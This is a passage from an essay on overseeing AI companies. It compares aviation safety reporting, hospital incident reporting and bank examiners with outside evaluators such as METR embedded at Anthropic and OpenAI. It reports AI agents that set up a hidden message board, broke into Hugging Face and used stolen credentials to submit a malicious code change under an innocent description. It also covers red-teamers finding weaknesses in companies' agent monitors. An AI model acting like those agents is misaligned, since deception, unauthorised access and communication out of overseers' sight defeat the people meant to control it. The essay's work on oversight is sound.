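Hindsight also affects how we judge the alert on 27 June. The responders didn't know, as we do now, that the agents it concerned would later attack Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts the responders handled that month, or how many of those were harmless. Letting the test continue was a more understandable mistake if they had seen 200 harmless alerts than if they had seen two.

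Managers can also make the opposite error before an accident and treat past success as proof of safety, as they did with Columbia and the Nimrod. Before Columbia's last mission, the shuttle programme's 113th, managers treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem. By the rule of three, 112 earlier flights without a loss caused by foam were compatible with a risk of up to about 2.7% per flight, or one loss in 37 flights, which is too high to treat as a maintenance problem.

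The quality of an inquiry also depends on who conducts it. OpenAI wrote its own account of the Hugging Face incident, with help from outside security experts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by three outsiders who had six days on OpenAI's premises, whereas Cullen heard evidence on 180 days. OpenAI's technical report focuses on technical lessons, and the company says it is still reviewing how its staff responded. The Australian government published its review's 18 recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations fit the causes. For the AI incidents, the public therefore knows least about why people who saw warnings didn't act.

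A company can partly correct for hindsight by asking people who don't know the outcome to make the decision again. OpenAI could take the information its responders had on 27 June, mix it with alerts from the same months that proved harmless, and ask engineers who don't know the case which tests they would stop. If most of them stopped the 27 June test and few of the others, the original decision was probably a lapse that training or clearer responsibility could correct. If they couldn't tell the alerts apart, the responders needed better information or a rule that stops the test by default.

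## Giving overseers direct access

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline told only its own staff about the incident. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both events in the history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

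### How aviation collects reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began inviting these reports in 1975. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, so pilots had a reason not to confess to it. It therefore arranged for NASA, which can't fine or suspend pilots, to receive and analyse the reports.

A pilot who lines up with the wrong runway and corrects herself just in time can report it to NASA on a form, online or on paper. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may phone her with questions. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so the caller knows the work. The top strip of the form carries her name and address. NASA stamps the strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy, removes anything else that could identify her or the people she mentions, and destroys the original. She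 can then use the strip to prove that she reported, and NASA can no longer reveal who she was.

According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), if a pilot reports her mistake to NASA, the FAA will not ask NASA for the report or use it to punish her. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, for example from a controller, it can still record a violation. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she reported the mistake within ten days, it was inadvertent and she has had no violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots who turn out to be unqualified. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

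NASA has no power to fix the problems it learns about, so it sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that does. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, an FAA office found that two charts gave different directions for waiting aircraft to circle, and arranged a correction. By the end of 2023 NASA had sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many of the other reports go into a public database, where researchers and airlines can look for patterns.

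These examples show that reports lead to repairs, but they don't show how many accidents the repairs prevented. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, navigation and training have improved too, and nobody ran a comparison without the reporting system.

AI companies could copy much of this design. An engineer who had approved an agent's harmful command could report it to a body with no power over her or her employer, and staff who understand AI agents could follow it up. Anonymity would be harder to provide, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, whereas thousands of pilots might have lined up with the wrong runway. A report that agents had set up a message board inside a software distribution service would identify the company, and perhaps the team, even with the names removed.

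### Why more reports may be good news

NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020. Reports fell by 39% because airlines had grounded much of their fleets during the pandemic, leaving fewer flights to report on, not because flying had become 39% safer.

The number of reports a hospital receives is just as easy to misread. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* surveyed 603 Japanese hospitals. Those with a critical care centre received 4.9 internal reports per bed each year, compared with 3.9 at the others. More may go wrong with very sick patients, but staff at these hospitals may also be better at noticing problems.

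A hospital ward can report more drug errors than another while making fewer. For example, nurses on one ward might make 100 errors a year and report 80, while nurses on another, giving out the same number of drugs, make 200 and report 40. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, found a similar pattern in American hospitals. Units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to talk about mistakes.

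A high number of reports can also be a bad sign. In *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses*, a survey in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, nurses who had reported more than 21 events rated safety at their workplace lower than nurses who had reported none. They may have worked in places where more went wrong, or lost faith after reporting many problems that nobody fixed. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether patients came to more harm.

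English regulators have used reporting rates to compare the safety of hospitals. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* tested this practice with data from the national reporting system, the largest of its kind in the world. It found no significant association between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate, and advised against the practice. Reporting may still be useful, because the system sent safety warnings to hospitals across the country, so a hospital that reported little could benefit from what others reported.

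To interpret a rise in reports, an organisation needs a second measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. For example, an AI company could have someone check 2,000 randomly chosen agent sessions every quarter. If staff reports tripled while the share of faulty sessions in the sample stayed the same, staff were probably reporting a larger share of the faults. Such a sample works only for common faults. Anthropic's review found unauthorised access in about one run in 23,500, and at that rate a sample of 2,000 runs would contain no such case about 92% of the time.

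### Looking for problems or for reassurance

Reports help only if managers want to hear them. In 2014 Mary Dixon-Woods, who had studied Michigan's infection programme, and her colleagues published a large study of culture in England's National Health Service that contrasted "problem-sensing" with "comfort-seeking" among senior managers. Problem-sensing managers look for weaknesses using several sources, including casual conversations. Comfort-seeking managers want to hear that all is well, so they concentrate on the measures that outsiders require and may dismiss a worried nurse as a complainer.

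Suppose a hospital board learns that staff completed 98% of their safety checks. A comfort-seeking board congratulates the staff and moves on, while a problem-sensing board might try to find out what the figure means by sending someone to a ward unannounced to ask the nurses which checks they skip on a busy night.

For the same project, researchers interviewed 107 hospital leaders, senior clinicians, regulators and others. *Beyond metrics?* reports that they asked each one how anybody could know the state of safety in an organisation. The paper is about "soft intelligence", information that people pick up by talking and watching and that doesn't fit easily into a spreadsheet. Interviews are good for explaining how managers miss things, but they are weaker evidence that patients live longer where managers look for problems, because a hospital's results depend on much else.

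The distinction also applies to how AI companies use outside evaluators. A company that wants to find problems will let an evaluator follow an unexpected lead, while one that wants reassurance can choose a question it expects to do well on and publicise the answer.

### Examiners who work inside banks

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its new arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. These inspectors read internal reports and question staff all year, so they can notice changes that an annual audit would miss.

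Some evidence suggests that closer supervision makes banks safer. American supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each district, so a bank can get more attention than a similar bank in another district. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), the economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used this difference to study the effects of supervision. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, and they grew no more slowly. Supervisors did not assign this attention at random, whereas California did randomize its workplace inspections, and the study covers supervision in general rather than resident examiners alone. But it measures what happened to the banks instead of how many problems examiners recorded.

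Examiners can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed, even when they have legal powers that METR lacks. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses and did not do enough to get the bank to fix the ones they identified.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

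On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

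Few evaluators get these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only group in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological and chemical risks for the company, is in the lowest and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

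In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table summarises the terms of these agreements, as described in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

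| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | One training run; a second assessment is not yet final |
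| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The access may still be deep within these limits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. An assessor who spends four months on one question may learn more about it than one who has unrestricted access for a week.

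But the limits make some failures hard to find. According to Mowshowitz, the assessors have no access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. An assessor with the source code could work out what a monitor can detect, but to learn that a team had switched it off for two weeks because it was slowing their work before a deadline, she might need to read the team's messages or talk to someone OpenAI had not selected.

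Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a mistaken or malicious remark. But if an engineer described the switched-off monitor and Apollo found no record of it, OpenAI could keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

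Some critics of these terms have their own disputes with OpenAI. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued the company, and three of the researchers Mowshowitz quotes had recently lost their jobs there. But the assessors themselves set out many of the limits in their announcements, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

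METR published its proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked companies to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, Mother Jones reports, METR wanted access comparable to that of an employee studying the same question, including training code. Anthropic's terms come close to this, except that they exclude model architecture. OpenAI's pilots meet some of METR's requests, but not the one for a broad survey of misbehaviour. Both comparisons rely on announcements by the companies and evaluators, and neither arrangement has run long enough to show how the companies will behave when an evaluator finds something embarrassing.

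AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, published a more general scale in January 2026. Its four levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots are near the lower end. METR's work at Anthropic is probably higher, but it is still well below the top, because METR sees the company largely through systems that Anthropic controls.

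### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much work even a narrow inquiry involves. Three people, one of them from the research group Redwood, at first had two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion and gave them about 285 of the transcripts it found, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a more complete set. The team eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. It considerably expanded and revised its report after both return visits, so a two-day investigation would have produced a poorer account.

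If the three had read for ten hours a day on all six days, they would have had about eight minutes for each transcript. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), more text than a person could read in weeks. So the three gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits.

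These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check properly. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a subtler case, an agent involved in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and had given the change an innocent description. The agent that summarised this for METR did not make the deception clear. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

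The investigation may also have had a common-cause failure, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR used to investigate them. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that METR would have noticed a lie. Using another company's model for some of the reading would have reduced this risk, though models from different companies share many errors. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

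OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered and agreed with METR on seven questions for it to address. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its response was adequate and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR couldn't run the main model involved or take data directly from OpenAI's systems, so it had to ask OpenAI instead. OpenAI let METR publish at most 30 extracts from the models' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

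### Can evaluators be thorough, independent and discreet?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners whose members rotate.

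Krell is right that six people can't certify that Anthropic has no serious problems, but they can find some. In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and found a number of others. These results are better evidence for access than a count of documents read, because each company learned of specific weaknesses it could repair. They don't show how many weaknesses remained.

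A small team can also increase its influence by choosing what to review at random. If METR picked 20 of a company's projects at random each quarter and read their logs closely, no project manager could assume that their own project's logs would go unread. The team would get a fairer picture of the company than if it read the logs of projects that managers had suggested.

METR is unusually frank about how its dependence on companies affects its reports. In a footnote to its report on the break-in, it says that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which judgement calls were affected.

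So far, METR doesn't seem to simply tell companies what they want to hear. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This is encouraging, but it is only one company's response to one critical review, and Anthropic could respond differently to a finding that threatened to delay a valuable model. A legal right of access would protect evaluators better than a company's goodwill.

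Money is a smaller problem for METR than for most evaluators. It takes no payment from OpenAI for its assessments. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it could have paid for the computing that OpenAI provided free, which a university group probably couldn't have done. But even METR needed OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text its agents could process, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

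Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to several competing companies is an attractive target for thieves, and a leak at one company could make all of them less willing to cooperate.

Technology can sometimes let an overseer test a model without either side revealing its secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini in which AVERI never saw the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and Google never saw AVERI's questions. Both parties first approved the software for the test. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a sealed part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from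 its run. Google couldn't train the model to pass those questions, and AVERI couldn't leak the weights. But AVERI gave its findings to Google confidentially and published no score, so the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini was. The method also suits a fixed set of questions better than an investigation, in which one answer determines whom to ask next.

Evaluators who find a danger still can't stop it. METR, for example, can publish its findings but can't halt a training run. NASA can't close a runway either, but it can alert the FAA or the airport, which can close it. A company could give its evaluators a similar channel by naming, in advance, a person who must respond to an urgent warning within a day and has the authority to pause the work. The evaluator would record the response, so that a later investigator could see who knew about the danger and what they decided. Without such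 an arrangement, an evaluator's warning could be delayed as long as OpenAI's email to Services Australia was.

If evaluators had the power to stop work themselves, they might hesitate to use it for fear of losing access, or managers might start to hide problems from them. Evaluators who regularly decide what work may continue also become partly responsible for it, which makes it harder for them to criticise those decisions later.

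### Channels for staff

Employees often know where to look. An engineer who feels safe talking could tell an outsider in five minutes what might otherwise take her a month of reading logs to discover. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. These conversations may be more valuable than additional transcripts, though encouragement is weaker than a promise that nobody will be punished for talking.

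OpenAI's staff have reason to be cautious. Mowshowitz reports that the company dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the break-in, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, other employees may now decide that it is safer to say nothing to an assessor than to guess what they are allowed to share. Clear rules on this would help both staff and assessors, so more procedure could give overseers better access here.

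Dixon-Woods, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Employee Voice About Transgressive or Disruptive Behavior*, studied an American academic medical centre whose policies encouraged staff to speak up about colleagues' bad behaviour. In confidential interviews, staff described two reasons for keeping quiet: they feared the consequences, and they believed nothing would change. A hotline that promises anonymity addresses only the fear, so someone also has to tell staff what happened after they reported.

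Since January 2026, California has required large developers of the most capable models to offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers, and to send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. The law also forbids retaliation. However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest safety risks, so an engineer in another role who notices a danger may have to rely on more general laws.

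Another weakness of an internal channel is that the company receives the report and decides what to do about it. Aviation avoided this by involving NASA. An embedded evaluator could receive a copy of the report. She would need to be able to meet employees without their managers knowing and to keep their names out of her notes. She would also have to check what they told her, since an employee may be mistaken or pursuing a grudge. For example, if an engineer reported that a monitor had been switched off on a particular day, the evaluator could request all of that week's logs to avoid revealing the source.

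### Fourteen days to look

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors. Unlike most of the forms and sign-offs that people call clutter, this procedure doesn't require anyone to fill anything in. It gives overseers time to examine a model before it can affect the next one and possibly spread a hidden fault to models that are harder to inspect.

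METR's six people would have 60 person-days if they spent the ten working days in that period on nothing else. The three investigators had 18 on OpenAI's premises. Sixty person-days is also more than it took to find new vulnerabilities in either company's monitoring. But 14 days may be too short a time to notice problems that develop slowly. At OpenAI, almost seven weeks passed between the first sign of the agents' message board and the break-in at Hugging Face.

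The wait helps only if somebody uses it to examine the model. The records of Anthropic's first break-ins went unread from April to July, and a required two-week delay at the start would have made no difference unless somebody had read them during that time. Anthropic could make the commitment easier to judge by publishing, for each new model, who examined it during the 14 days, what they had access to and what they found.

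After two weeks, an evaluator may have found something worrying that she can't yet explain. If work starts automatically on the fifteenth day, she has only those two weeks to prove that the model is dangerous, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to answer her questions slowly. If someone at Anthropic must first decide that the model is safe enough to use, slow answers delay the company's own work.
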